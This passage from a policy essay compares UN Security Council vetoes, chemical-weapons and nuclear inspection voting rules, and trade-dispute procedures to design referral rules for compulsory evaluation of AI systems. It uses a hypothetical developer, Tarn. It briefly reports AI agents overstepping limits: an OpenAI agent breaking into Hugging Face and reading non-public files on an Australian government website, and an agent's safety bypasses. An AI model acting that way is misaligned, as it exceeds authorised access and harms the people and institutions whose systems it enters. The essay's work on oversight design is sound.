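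The Libya referral came much faster. On 26 February 2011, at its *6491st meeting* (2011), the UN Security Council voted 15 to 0 to refer events there since 15 February, only eleven days earlier. Colonel Gaddafi had little support left by then. The Arab League and the African Union had condemned the violence, and Libya's own ambassador had asked for the referral. India's representative observed that five of the fifteen members, three of them permanent, did not belong to the Court. All five still voted to refer another country to it.

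In February 2013, a UN commission concluded that the International Criminal Court was the right place to try crimes committed in Syria's civil war. France did not put a referral to the vote until 22 May 2014, at the UN Security Council's *7180th meeting* (2014). Thirteen members voted for it, but Russia and China, Syria's protectors, vetoed it.

China's ambassador called for all parties to respect human rights and avoid hurting the innocent (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2014), and China's government did not defend the crimes. During the Darfur debate, China had said it could not accept the Court's jurisdiction over a state that had not consented. The principle is coherent, but China had since set it aside over Libya, citing the special situation there. Opponents of referral often argue that prosecutions make peace harder to negotiate. France's ambassador replied that Syria had no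 peace process to disturb.

The American ambassador, Samantha Power, added that nobody had proposed a referral earlier because they feared a veto. More than 160,000 people had died by the time of the vote. A count of vetoes will understate their effect because it leaves out the proposals that members never made. An AI referral body with a veto might record no vetoes for the same reason. If one member were certain to protect Tarn, the others might not bother to propose an evaluation of its agent.

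### Exemptions and unpaid bills

The two referrals that passed came with conditions. The Libya resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *In Swift, Decisive Action, Security Council Imposes Tough Measures on Libyan Regime* (2011), gives every country outside the Court exclusive jurisdiction over its own people for anything they do in Libya in operations the Council has set up or authorised. Three weeks later the Council authorised military action to protect civilians there. The exemption covered American aircrews in the campaign but not French and British ones, because their countries belong to the Court.

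The Darfur resolution contained a similar clause, and the American representative said the Council had included it "at our request". The Philippines voted in favour but complained about veto threats and warned that the clause was damaging the Court's credibility. Algeria spoke of double standards. In 2014, according to UN diplomats quoted by The Moscow Times (2014), the United States backed a draft referring Syria to the Court only after making sure that the Court could not prosecute Israel over its occupation of the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967.

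This is direct evidence that permanent members shape referrals to spare themselves and their allies, but weaker evidence that the referrals were unfair to anyone who was investigated. The exemptions did not cover the Sudanese and Libyan officials suspected of the worst crimes, and the American objection to jurisdiction without consent has some force. The United States also pointed out that even countries joining the Court could opt out of its jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. The more serious selectivity is in which cases pass at all. Darfur and Libya passed because no permanent member cared enough about either government to block them. The strength of the evidence did not decide the outcome, since the evidence on Syria was strong too.

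Both resolutions also left the Court's members and voluntary donors to pay for the investigations, although the Rome Statute had envisaged UN money for cases that the Council refers. In 2005 the United States threatened to withhold funding from the UN if anyone reversed this arrangement. The Council could therefore take credit for a referral without providing staff for the investigation.

The Security Council did little to enforce its referrals of Darfur and Libya to the International Criminal Court. The Libya resolution obliged the Libyan authorities to cooperate with the Court but only urged other states to do so. The Court issued warrants for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009 and 2010, but he kept travelling abroad for years. The Council took no action against the governments that judges reported for failing to arrest him. The first conviction over Darfur, of a militia leader,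 came in October 2025, more than twenty years after the referral.

An AI referral could have the same gaps. A resolution might order an evaluation of Tarn's agent but exempt every version an army uses, provide no money for evaluators, and oblige no government to make Tarn open its servers. It would still count as a referral, and Tarn's rivals abroad would probably face stricter terms.

### When a veto protects an investigation

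Under Article 16 of the Rome Statute, the Council can pass a Chapter VII resolution asking the Court to pause an investigation or prosecution for twelve months, and can renew the request. The resolution needs nine votes and no veto, as a referral does, so it is also hard for a government to stop an investigation this way.

In November 2013, African members of the Security Council proposed a one-year pause in the International Criminal Court's cases against Kenya's president and deputy president. Seven members voted in favour and eight abstained. The proposal fell two votes short of the nine it needed, so no veto was necessary to block it. If Russia proposed a pause in the court's Ukraine investigation, Britain, France or the United States could veto it alone.

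The protection has limits, because a permanent member can use its veto on other matters as leverage. In June 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of a UN mission in Bosnia. Two weeks later the Council unanimously requested a year's immunity for peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the Court. It renewed the request in 2003, but the United States dropped its bid for another renewal in 2004, after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners in Iraq became public.

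The treaty's rules for the crime of aggression, roughly the waging of an illegal war, are more complicated, but deadlock in the Council still delays a case without ending it. Before investigating on their own initiative or at a member state's request, prosecutors must check whether the Council has found that an act of aggression took place. If the Council makes no such finding within six months, they can proceed with the authorisation of the Court's pre-trial judges, unless the Council has ordered a pause. But governments accepted this only with a large exception: the Court cannot use these routes for aggression by a non-member's nationals or on a non-member's territory.

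A veto always favours whatever happens if the Council does nothing. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal relied on this in its "snapback" rule, under which old sanctions returned unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

### Inquiries ended by veto

A mandate that expires can be vetoed each time it comes up for renewal, even if every member agreed to create it. In August 2015 the Council unanimously set up a joint inquiry with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. Other inspectors were already establishing whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, and the joint inquiry was to identify who had used them. It blamed Syrian government forces for four attacks and Islamic State for two.

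The inquiry's mandate was due to expire in November 2017. Russia, the Syrian government's ally, vetoed a renewal on 24 October, two days before the inquiry reported that the government was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia reasonably argued that members should read the report before deciding, but after the report came out it vetoed another renewal on 16 November and a thirty-day extension the next day. It also criticised the inquiry's methods, including the failure to visit the site of the attack. A better mandate could have addressed that complaint, but the vetoes left nobody responsible for identifying attackers.

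The second inquiry concerned North Korea. A panel of experts had monitored the sanctions against the country's nuclear and missile programmes since 2009, and the Council had renewed the panel's mandate every year. By 2024 the panel was looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine, which would have broken sanctions Russia had voted for. On 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed at the end of April. Russia said the sanctions were outdated and should have an expiry date.

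Russia had a clear conflict of interest here, but the Charter did not prevent it from voting, and its veto alone was enough to remove the sanctions monitors. The sanctions stayed in force because they had no end date. Lifting them would take a resolution, which the United States could veto.

The figures for the referrals and the failed renewals look odd side by side:

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
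|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer Darfur, 2005 | 11 | 0 | 4 | Passed |
| Refer Libya, 2011 | 15 | 0 | 0 | Passed |
| Refer Syria, 2014 | 13 | 2 | 0 | Vetoed |
| Renew Syria chemical inquiry, 24 October 2017 | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |
| Renew it, 16 November 2017 | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |
| Extend it by 30 days, 17 November 2017 | 12 | 2 | 1 | Vetoed |
| Renew North Korea panel, 2024 | 13 | 1 | 1 | Vetoed |

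Every vetoed proposal had at least as many votes in favour as the Darfur referral, so lowering the threshold from nine votes to eight, or to five, would not have changed any of the outcomes.

### Ways round the veto

Governments that lost these votes looked for other bodies that could do part of the work. One substitute already existed. Since the late 1980s, the UN Secretary-General has been able to investigate whether chemical or biological weapons have been used, at the request of any member state and without asking the Council. The other three substitutes were introduced after vetoes.

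| Substitute | How it starts | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's mechanism | Any UN member asks | Send experts to test for chemical or biological weapons | Enter without consent |
| Evidence mechanism for Syria, 2016 | General Assembly vote, 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions | Collect evidence and build case files | Prosecute anyone or compel testimony |
| OPCW attribution team, 2018 | Vote of treaty members, 82 to 24 | Name those responsible for attacks in Syria | Punish them or force its way in |
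| Debate after each veto, 2022 | Automatically, within ten working days | Make the vetoing state's decision a subject of public debate | Overturn the veto |

The Secretary-General's mechanism most resembles a trigger for an evaluation, because one state's request can start it. Syria's government asked for an investigation in March 2013, after an attack near Aleppo, and other countries asked for inquiries into further attacks. The two sides then argued for months about which sites the experts could visit. The experts reached Damascus on 18 August, three days before rockets filled with sarin hit its suburbs. They collected samples and confirmed within weeks that somebody had used sarin on a large scale, but their mandate did not allow them to identify who. The low threshold for requests led to a good investigation of a narrow question, but only after the host government let the investigators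 in.

The General Assembly, where all UN members have a vote and none has a veto, created the evidence mechanism two and a half years after the vetoed referral. Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers. The new body could not bring a case before the Court, because the Court still had no jurisdiction over most of the crimes, and the Syrian government refused to let the body's staff into the country. Working from outside Syria, they gathered documents and testimony and shared them with national prosecutors, mostly in Europe, some of whom were trying Syrians who had moved there. After the government fell in December 2024, the staff could finally visit Damascus. The evidence they had preserved for years was still available, whereas a failed referral alone would have left none.

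The OPCW's team came closest to replacing the investigation that the veto had ended. Russia belongs to the chemical weapons treaty but has no veto under it, because decisions of substance need only two-thirds of the members present and voting. The decision that led to the team's creation passed with 82 of 106 votes, or 77%. The team's first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three chemical attacks in 2017. A year later the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights, a modest penalty for such attacks but more than the Council had imposed.

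This worked because the treaty already existed and Syria had joined it in 2013. The organisation had laboratories, trained inspectors and its own voting rule, so its members only had to widen its task. Because the North Korea panel had no such institution behind it, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team in October 2024. The team can publish findings, but it has no UN mandate and neither Russia nor China takes part, so both can dismiss it more easily than a panel they helped appoint.

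The debate rule is much weaker. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote in April 2022 and used it two years later, after the North Korea veto. Russia had to defend its veto before the whole membership, but the panel still closed. Such debates may deter a government that cares about its reputation with smaller countries, but they will not deter one that thinks the inquiry would do it more damage than the debate.

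### What the Council has done about AI

The Council has discussed AI often since its first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023. At that meeting, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that governments could hold companies to account by developing reliable ways to evaluate AI systems, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. The Council has not since given anyone the power to order an evaluation.

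The highest-profile session came on 23 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed its break-in at Hugging Face. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common testing standards, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that he also said the dangers were serious enough to concern the Council, not just economy or technology ministries. The developers were asking governments for more oversight, though standards and reporting are much less intrusive than compulsory evaluation.

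Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council to concentrate on sharing good practice and "not establishing a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The United States had also rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies a year earlier, as the Stimson Center, an American research institute, noted after the Council's debate of September 2025.

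Russia has opposed a larger role for the Council on other grounds. In December 2024 it warned against Western-led rules, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. In 2025 it argued that the Council would duplicate work elsewhere in the UN. China sounds more favourable. In September 2026 its ambassador called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. But general support for cooperation does not commit China to letting foreign evaluators into a Chinese laboratory.

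Britain and France are the permanent members most in favour of common rules. At the September meeting the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. But France was the only permanent member to join a statement on AI that Slovenia organised on 31 December 2025, with Denmark and Greece. The signatories committed to keep following AI's implications for peace and security. According to the Stimson Center, the statement took no position on how to govern AI because states disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing it.

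Most of the Council's discussion of AI has been about war. At an open debate on 24 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres named three main risks: military uses of AI, disinformation, and an uncontrolled race driven by business and geopolitical rivalry (Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*). An evaluation could be relevant to all three, but a request to examine one company's model would be new for the Council.

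The Council would also need better technical advice. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) finds that the Council has no structured access to AI expertise and struggles to establish who is responsible for harm. The Council has not settled when an AI danger amounts to a threat to peace, the legal condition for binding measures under Chapter VII. The centre recommends regular briefings and better use of the Council's existing expert groups, because the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new body.

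### Should the Council be able to refer an AI system?

If the Council acquired the power to refer AI models for compulsory evaluation under its ordinary voting rule, the United States and China could each veto the evaluation of their own companies' models. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* describes them as the two dominant countries in AI development. Britain is home to Google DeepMind's headquarters and France to Mistral, so four of the five permanent members would have a developer to protect.

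On the day of the September meeting, Australia's prime minister told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and read non-public files. Under a rule like the Court's for member states, Australia could refer the model on its own, because the intrusion affected a computer system on its territory. Under the Council's rule, a referral would need nine votes and no American veto, and Australia could not vote because it has no seat on the Council.

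There is still a good case for giving the Council a role. It is the only international body that can bind every country, including those that would never sign a treaty on AI. It can also act quickly, as it did over Libya. Its permanent members agree most easily when none of them wants to protect the source of the danger, and AI will produce such cases. If a criminal group were running a stolen model from a country with no working government, the United States and China might both want it found and examined. Before their leaders met in September, the two governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. That is some evidence of a shared interest, though they have not extended it to inspections.

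Defenders of the veto would go further and argue that a state that vetoes a referral would refuse to cooperate anyway, so the veto saves the Council from issuing orders it cannot enforce. Evaluators need the developer's weights and records, which for most leading models are in the United States or China. If the US government refuses access, a Council vote will not secure it. The American reaction to the Court supports this argument, since the United States has imposed sanctions on Court officials over investigations of US personnel and of Israel that went ahead without a Council referral.

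This is a strong argument against expecting a referral to force an American laboratory to give investigators access, but it does not show that one government should be able to stop everyone else from requesting an evaluation. Investigators can learn much without the developer's cooperation, as the Syria mechanism did from outside the country. After an incident like the Australian one, they could examine the victim's logs, interview its staff and test the model through the customer interface. The American government could still refuse further access, but unless it could veto the referral, it would face the embarrassment of publicly refusing a specific request with the evidence already on file.

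Article 16 of the Rome Statute suggests a more useful role for the Council. An independent body could make the referral, and the Council could pause the resulting evaluation for a fixed time if nine members agreed and no permanent member objected. The United States could not then stop an evaluation of an American model on its own. But it also could not get a pause if China objected, even when a referral was hostile or the evaluators were about to see military secrets. China would have strong reason to object, and the United States would do the same if the developer were Chinese. Both governments would foresee this, so they would probably demand that the rules themselves protect secrets, or refuse to join.

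Letting the Council refer models would do little harm if other referrers kept their powers. It would add a way to reach countries outside any agreement, and a veto would block only the Council's own referrals. The danger is that permanent members would insist on making Council referral the only route. The United States took that position on the Court in 2005, when it said investigations of non-members' nationals should require either their government's consent or a decision by the Council. If the same condition applied to AI, no American or Chinese developer would face a compulsory evaluation unless its own government allowed it.

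## Voting rules: how many votes start or stop an inspection

Most bodies that order inspections give no member a veto, so the outcome depends on how many votes a decision requires and what happens if that number isn't reached.

Under a start vote, an inspection begins only if enough members vote for it, while under a stop vote it goes ahead unless enough members vote against it. The same opinions can produce opposite results under the two rules. In the Tarn example, five of nine members wanted an evaluation but the rule required six, so the agent went untested. If the rule had instead required six votes to cancel, the four doubters would have fallen two short and the evaluation would have begun.

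A blocking minority is the smallest group whose refusal prevents a decision. It can block an inspection if a vote is needed to start one, but it protects the inspection if a vote is needed to stop it. Abstentions have the same effect. Because governments often abstain to avoid offending anyone, the choice between these rules can matter more than the exact threshold.

### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

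The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined, contains the best-known rule for stopping an inspection by vote. Any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of any site on another member's territory, declared or not. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the treaty's Executive Council then has 12 hours to cancel the inspection. Cancelling requires three quarters of all Council members to find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may take part in the decision, and the Council's deliberations may not delay the inspection.

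Cancelling an inspection takes the votes of three quarters of the Council's 41 members, which means 31. Any 11 members can therefore prevent cancellation by not voting for it, even if they abstain or are absent. If both states concerned sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote, and the article is unclear on whether "all its members" still means 41. If it does, nine members are enough to prevent cancellation, but if it means 39, ten are needed.

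The international lawyer Masahiko Asada points out in *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2005) that the rule also means members have to discuss what is wrong with the request rather than whether the evidence for it is good enough. Asada concludes that a request would lead to an inspection almost automatically.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires votes to start an inspection rather than to stop one. It is not in force, because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Under its text, any member may request an inspection of a suspected test site, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must approve the request within 96 hours (CTBTO, 2023). The 30-vote threshold was a compromise, as China had wanted a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes.

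Once an inspection is under way, the inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days, and they continue unless a majority of the whole Council then votes within 72 hours to stop them.

| Decision | Votes it takes | Members who can prevent it | The same, if both states concerned sit on the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a chemical weapons challenge inspection | 31 of 41 | 11 | 9 or 10 |
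| Start a test-ban inspection | 30 of 51 | 22 | 20 |
| Stop a test-ban inspection after the progress report | 26 of 51 | 26 | 24 |

If 40% of a council favours an inspection, 20% opposes it and the rest abstain, the request fails under the test-ban rule, although supporters outnumber opponents two to one. Under the chemical weapons rule, the inspection goes ahead, and would do so even if every abstainer voted against it.

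The test-ban treaty also requires a separate majority vote before inspectors may drill. An AI law could likewise let evaluators read Tarn's logs and question its agent through the customer interface unless members voted to stop them, but require a vote of approval before they examined the weights. Members who worry about intrusion would then have less reason to oppose the initial inspection.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

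Mathews recalls that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four challenge inspections a year. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirmed that no state had requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997.

That still seems to be true. In March 2026, five European governments in a dispute with Russia took the milder step of formally requesting clarification. Russia replied eight days later, and France followed up in May, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). At the treaty's annual conference in November, Britain accused Russia of using riot-control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. As the next step, it called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States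 Parties*.

Governments have not lacked suspicions. In 2003 the United States told the other members that it believed Iran had stockpiled several kinds of chemical agent, and it named Sudan as a concern too, but it requested no inspection of either. Asada gives four likely reasons:

- An inspection might find nothing, and the public might take that as proof of innocence. Washington would then find it harder to justify acting alone.
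- The accused state could retaliate with a request of its own. This would be awkward for the United States, because a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and using that power would breach the treaty.
- A request has to include evidence, which could reveal intelligence sources.
- The requesting government may have other business with the accused one that it does not want to upset.

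The fear of retaliation looks well founded. In October 2021 Britain, backed by 44 other countries, asked Russia for clarification about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, a step Meier and Kelle (2021) describe as the mildest the treaty offers. Two days later Russia submitted 235 pages of documents and put its own questions to Germany, France and Sweden, whose laboratories had identified the poison. Meier and Kelle thought that a challenge inspection might provoke a similar response, might find nothing, and might lead Russia to threaten to leave the treaty.

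Challenge inspections have gone unused partly because easier tools exist. The OPCW has sent teams to Syria, Ukraine, Malaysia and Britain, among others, without a challenge inspection. But such teams usually depend on an invitation, so they don't explain why nobody used the rule against an unwilling state. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three governments that bombed suspected Syrian chemical sites in April 2018 should instead have requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest procedure.

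The power to inspect might deter cheating even if it is never used. Britain has argued that regular use would make it a stronger deterrent. India replied that nobody should treat entering another's house as routine. The evidence can't settle this, since nobody knows who would have cheated without the threat of inspection. But a violator who has watched governments make accusations for decades without requesting an inspection has little reason to expect one.

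A stop vote therefore removes the council's power to block an inspection but leaves one government to make the accusation and face the consequences. An AI law can reduce that problem by letting an independent panel or a permanent staff make referrals, because Tarn's home government cannot easily retaliate against them by demanding an inspection of their laboratories. The law can also make a referral sound less like an accusation. In 2000, South Africa proposed a technical visit for chemical weapons cases in which a government was unsure what was happening but wasn't alleging a breach. European governments made inspections of military exercises less accusatory too. Their 1986 agreement required a state to have doubts and give reasons before it sent inspectors. By 1994, when such visits had become routine, they had dropped both requirements.

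### Special inspections and referrals of nuclear cases

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its 35-member Board of Governors decides most matters by a simple majority of those present and voting, so abstentions count for neither side.

Routine inspections deal mainly with material that a country has declared. If they leave doubts, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can seek a special inspection, which covers additional places or records. The Director General can request one without a vote. If the country refuses, the IAEA's Board can find that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the country to allow it. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, the agency has used the special inspection procedure only twice, in Romania in 1992, at the government's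 request, and in North Korea in 1993.

North Korea said it had separated plutonium from spent fuel in a single campaign, but the inspectors' samples did not fit that account, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The Arms Control Association's *Comments and Background on IAEA Action on North Korea* (1993) reports that American intelligence had also found two apparent nuclear waste stores that North Korea had tried to camouflage. On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked to see both sites. The Board backed the request on 25 February. North Korea replied that the sites were military, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

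On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the country to the Security Council. The Council urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. That November Blix reported that the non-compliance "has been widening", according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Inspectors never carried out the special inspection.

| Board vote | For | Against | Abstained | What followed |
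|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer North Korea, April 1993 | 28 | 2 | 4 | Council appeal without sanctions |
| Refer North Korea again, February 2003 | 31 | 0 | 2 | No Council action |
| Refer Iran, February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | UN sanctions from December 2006 |
| Refer Syria, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 | No Council action |
| Find Iran in non-compliance, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | No immediate referral |
| Refer Iran, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Council measures unlikely |

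Russia and Cuba abstained in the second North Korean vote (Aita 2003). In each of the Iranian cases, the IAEA Board voted separately on whether Iran was in non-compliance and on whether to refer it to the UN Security Council. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it five months later. The Security Council then demanded that Iran suspend its programmes (JNS, *In first since 2005, IAEA declares Iran in nuclear noncompliance*). In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance without referring it, and two members did not vote, according to the Saudi Gazette. Diplomats told Murphy, a Reuters reporter, that a referral would take another resolution. Israel attacked Iran the next day. The Board referred Iran 15 months later, with Russia, China and Niger voting against (Al-Monitor, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

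The Syrian referral passed with the support of only 17 of the Board's 35 members because so many others abstained or stayed away. If the IAEA had required a majority of all members, as the EU's scientific panel does for an alert, the referral would have failed by one vote. The test-ban treaty's threshold, about 59% of members, would have required 21 votes and blocked both the referral and the 2025 finding on Iran. Under a rule like the one for chemical weapons inspections, which go ahead unless members vote to stop them, opponents would have needed 27 votes in each case, and they never had more than six.

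The low threshold for referral achieved little, however, because the Security Council had a higher one for acting. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) wrote soon after the Syrian vote that the Council would do nothing, since Russia and China had opposed the referral. CTV News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* makes the same point about Iran's referral in 2026. Of the five referrals, only Iran's in 2006 led to sanctions, and Russia and China had voted for that one.

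The Syrian case was also referred to the UN Security Council without a special inspection. Israel had bombed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007, and the IAEA concluded that it was probably a reactor. The American envoy complained that Syria had refused for three years to cooperate with the investigation (KUNC's *Syria Nuclear Probe Heads to U.N. Security Council* (2011)). Washington urged the Director General, Yukiya Amano, to request a special inspection, but he did not. Olli Heinonen, who had led the agency's investigation, called it "a logical step". Another former official, Bruno Pellaud, thought a Syrian refusal would have strengthened the referral. Amano may have judged that a refusal would only make the agency look powerless, as it had in North Korea. Whatever his reason, no voting rule could have helped, because he alone decided whether to request the inspection.

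### Trade disputes and the Iran snapback

The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes a review even harder to block than the chemical weapons treaty does. When one government complains about another's trade rules, the members set up a panel of experts to judge the complaint unless everyone present agrees not to. That includes the complainant, so in practice the other members cannot block a panel. The accused government can object the first time the request comes up, but this only delays the panel until a later meeting. Under the older trade system, setting up a panel traditionally required consensus in favour, so the accused government could block the case against it.

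WTO members have started more than 600 disputes since 1995, while members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never requested a challenge inspection. Letting members vote to stop a case evidently doesn't deter requests by itself. A trade complaint offers the complainant's exporters something concrete, and governments see such complaints as normal. A government that alleges a secret weapons programme angers the accused government and may get no evidence.

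Making one decision automatic does not stop members from blocking others. Appointing judges to the WTO's appeals court still requires consensus, so a single member can block an appointment. The United States did so repeatedly, and the court lost its quorum in December 2019. Since then, governments that lose before a panel have been able to appeal to a court that cannot hear the case. An AI law with automatic referrals would have the same weakness if one member could block the evaluators' budget.

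The UN Security Council normally has to vote to impose sanctions, but the Iran snapback reversed that default. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear work. Any participant that thought Iran was seriously violating the deal could notify the Council, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote.

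France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the proposal to keep the sanctions lifted failed without a veto, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, and the sanctions returned about a week later. The default still determined the outcome. An ordinary resolution to impose sanctions would have had just the nine votes it needed, but Russia and China would have vetoed it.

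Russia and China refused to recognise the result. The snapback also did not restore inspectors' access to Iran's nuclear sites. According to Al-Monitor, the IAEA had been without access to the most important ones since June 2025. A reversed default can bring back a penalty much more reliably than an inspection, because other governments apply the penalty themselves, while inspectors need the host to let them in.

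It also makes the right to invoke the rule very valuable. In 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to use the snapback. Meier and Kelle describe this as an attempted misuse. Most Council members rejected the attempt, arguing that the United States was no longer a participant. The law has to be clear about who may make a request that takes effect unless others stop it.

### A worked example with five conflicted members

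A calculation shows how much the voting rule can matter. Suppose a referring body has 15 members, five of whom have a conflict of interest and always vote against referring the developer they favour. The other ten judge each case independently, and each votes for a warranted referral with probability 0.7 and for an unwarranted one with probability 0.2.

If a referral takes nine votes, nine of the ten independent members must support it. The chance of exactly *k* supporters among ten is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of ten, times *p* to the power *k*, times (1 − *p*) to the power 10 − *k*. For a warranted referral this gives:

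- exactly nine supporters: 10 × 0.7^9 × 0.3 = 0.121
- all ten: 0.7^10 = 0.028

The combined probability of a referral is 0.149, or about 15%, so a body whose unconflicted members are each right 70% of the time fails to refer a dangerous system in about 85% of cases.

Lowering the threshold to eight adds the chance of exactly eight supporters, 45 × 0.7^8 × 0.3^2 = 0.233, and brings the total to 38%. A threshold of six gives 85%, five gives 95% and four gives 99%. The chance is also 99% if a referral goes ahead unless 12 of the 15 members vote to stop it. The five conflicted members always object, so they need seven of the other ten to join them, and they fail whenever at least four support the referral. This calculation assumes that everyone who does not support the referral votes to stop it. If some abstained, more referrals would go ahead.

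The same sums with 0.2 in place of 0.7 give the chance of an unwarranted evaluation. In the last column below, the five conflicted members instead favour a competitor of the developer, so they always vote for the referral.

| Rule | Warranted referral goes ahead | Unwarranted referral goes ahead | Unwarranted referral, if the five always support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine votes of 15 | 15% | under 0.001% | 12% |
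| Eight votes of 15 | 38% | under 0.01% | 32% |
| The five recused, six votes of ten | 85% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Any five votes | 95% | 3% | 100% |
| Unless 12 vote to stop | 99% | 12% | 100% |

If even one conflicted opponent had a veto, every figure in the first two columns would be zero.

Recusal does not raise these low figures unless the voting threshold also falls. If the five conflicted members were recused and the rule still required nine votes, the chance would stay at 15%. Lowering the threshold to six raises it to 85%, and would do so even if the conflicted members stayed and voted against. A law that provides for recusal must therefore also specify whether recusals reduce the number of votes required.

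The last column shows the benefit of recusal. Under the two most permissive rules, five hostile members can refer a competitor whenever they like. Recusal gives the same figures whether the conflicted members favor or oppose referral, which matters because whoever drafts the law may not know which way they will lean. However, it requires somebody to identify the conflicted members correctly.

The choice among the permissive rules depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the body considers 100 proposals, of which 20 are warranted, and the conflicted members oppose them all. Recusal with a vote of six of ten lets through about 17 warranted evaluations and fewer than one unwarranted. Letting any five members refer a system adds about two of each, which seems worthwhile. Switching from that rule to the stop vote adds fewer than one warranted evaluation and about seven unwarranted ones,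 which is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous system is about ten times as bad as testing a harmless one. It probably is for a model that could help build a biological weapon, but it isn't for a chatbot whose danger is doubtful.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that members' votes are statistically independent, which is unrealistic because members read the same file, talk to each other and hear the same lobbyists. Suppose that half the time the developer presents a persuasive defence and each independent member supports a warranted referral with probability 0.5, and that otherwise the probability is 0.9. The average is still 0.7, but the members now tend to be wrong together. The chance of a warranted evaluation under the nine-vote rule rises from 15% to 37%, because members who vote alike reach a high threshold more often. With recusal and a threshold of six votes in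 ten, the chance falls from 85% to 69%. Under the stop vote it falls from 99% to 91%, so the body misses about one dangerous system in 12 instead of one in 94.

Shared errors also produce more needless evaluations. If each member's probability of supporting an unwarranted referral is 0.35 after alarming news and 0.05 otherwise, again averaging 0.2, the stop vote lets through 24% of unwarranted referrals instead of 12%. The rules rank the same in both cases, but the differences between them shrink, and no threshold corrects for ten members relying on the same misleading briefing. Giving members separate access to evidence could help more than changing the threshold again.

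Conflicted members are also less predictable than the example assumes. Russia and China voted to refer Iran in 2006 but voted against referring it 20 years later.

### Frivolous requests

A rule that lets almost every request through needs some protection against bad ones. The chemical weapons treaty obliges members to avoid unfounded requests, and its Executive Council reviews afterwards whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. If it did, the Council must consider whether that state should pay some of the inspection's costs.

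The test-ban treaty has more detailed rules. A request must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on technical information the requesting state has gathered itself, such as by satellite. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it must consider penalties. CTBTO lists charging the requesting state for the preparations and suspending its rights to request inspections and to serve on the Council.

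Nobody knows how well these penalties would work, since no one has ever requested an inspection under either treaty. The penalties could also deter honest requests. A government that is 60% sure of a violation faces a 40% chance that the inspectors will find nothing, and its enemies would then call the request abusive. The test-ban treaty partly addresses this problem by reserving its specific penalties for cases where the Council rejects a request or ends an inspection early because the request was frivolous or abusive, so finding nothing is not enough to trigger them.

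An AI law should make the same distinction. If Tarn's main competitor sent the referring body a forged log, a fine and a temporary ban on further reports would be reasonable. If the engineer at the water company reported two real bypasses and the evaluators concluded that the agent was safe, a penalty would only discourage other engineers from reporting. There would also be less need for penalties if outside reports only informed the referring body and could not start an evaluation directly. The chemical weapons treaty can't do this because each member can make referrals itself.

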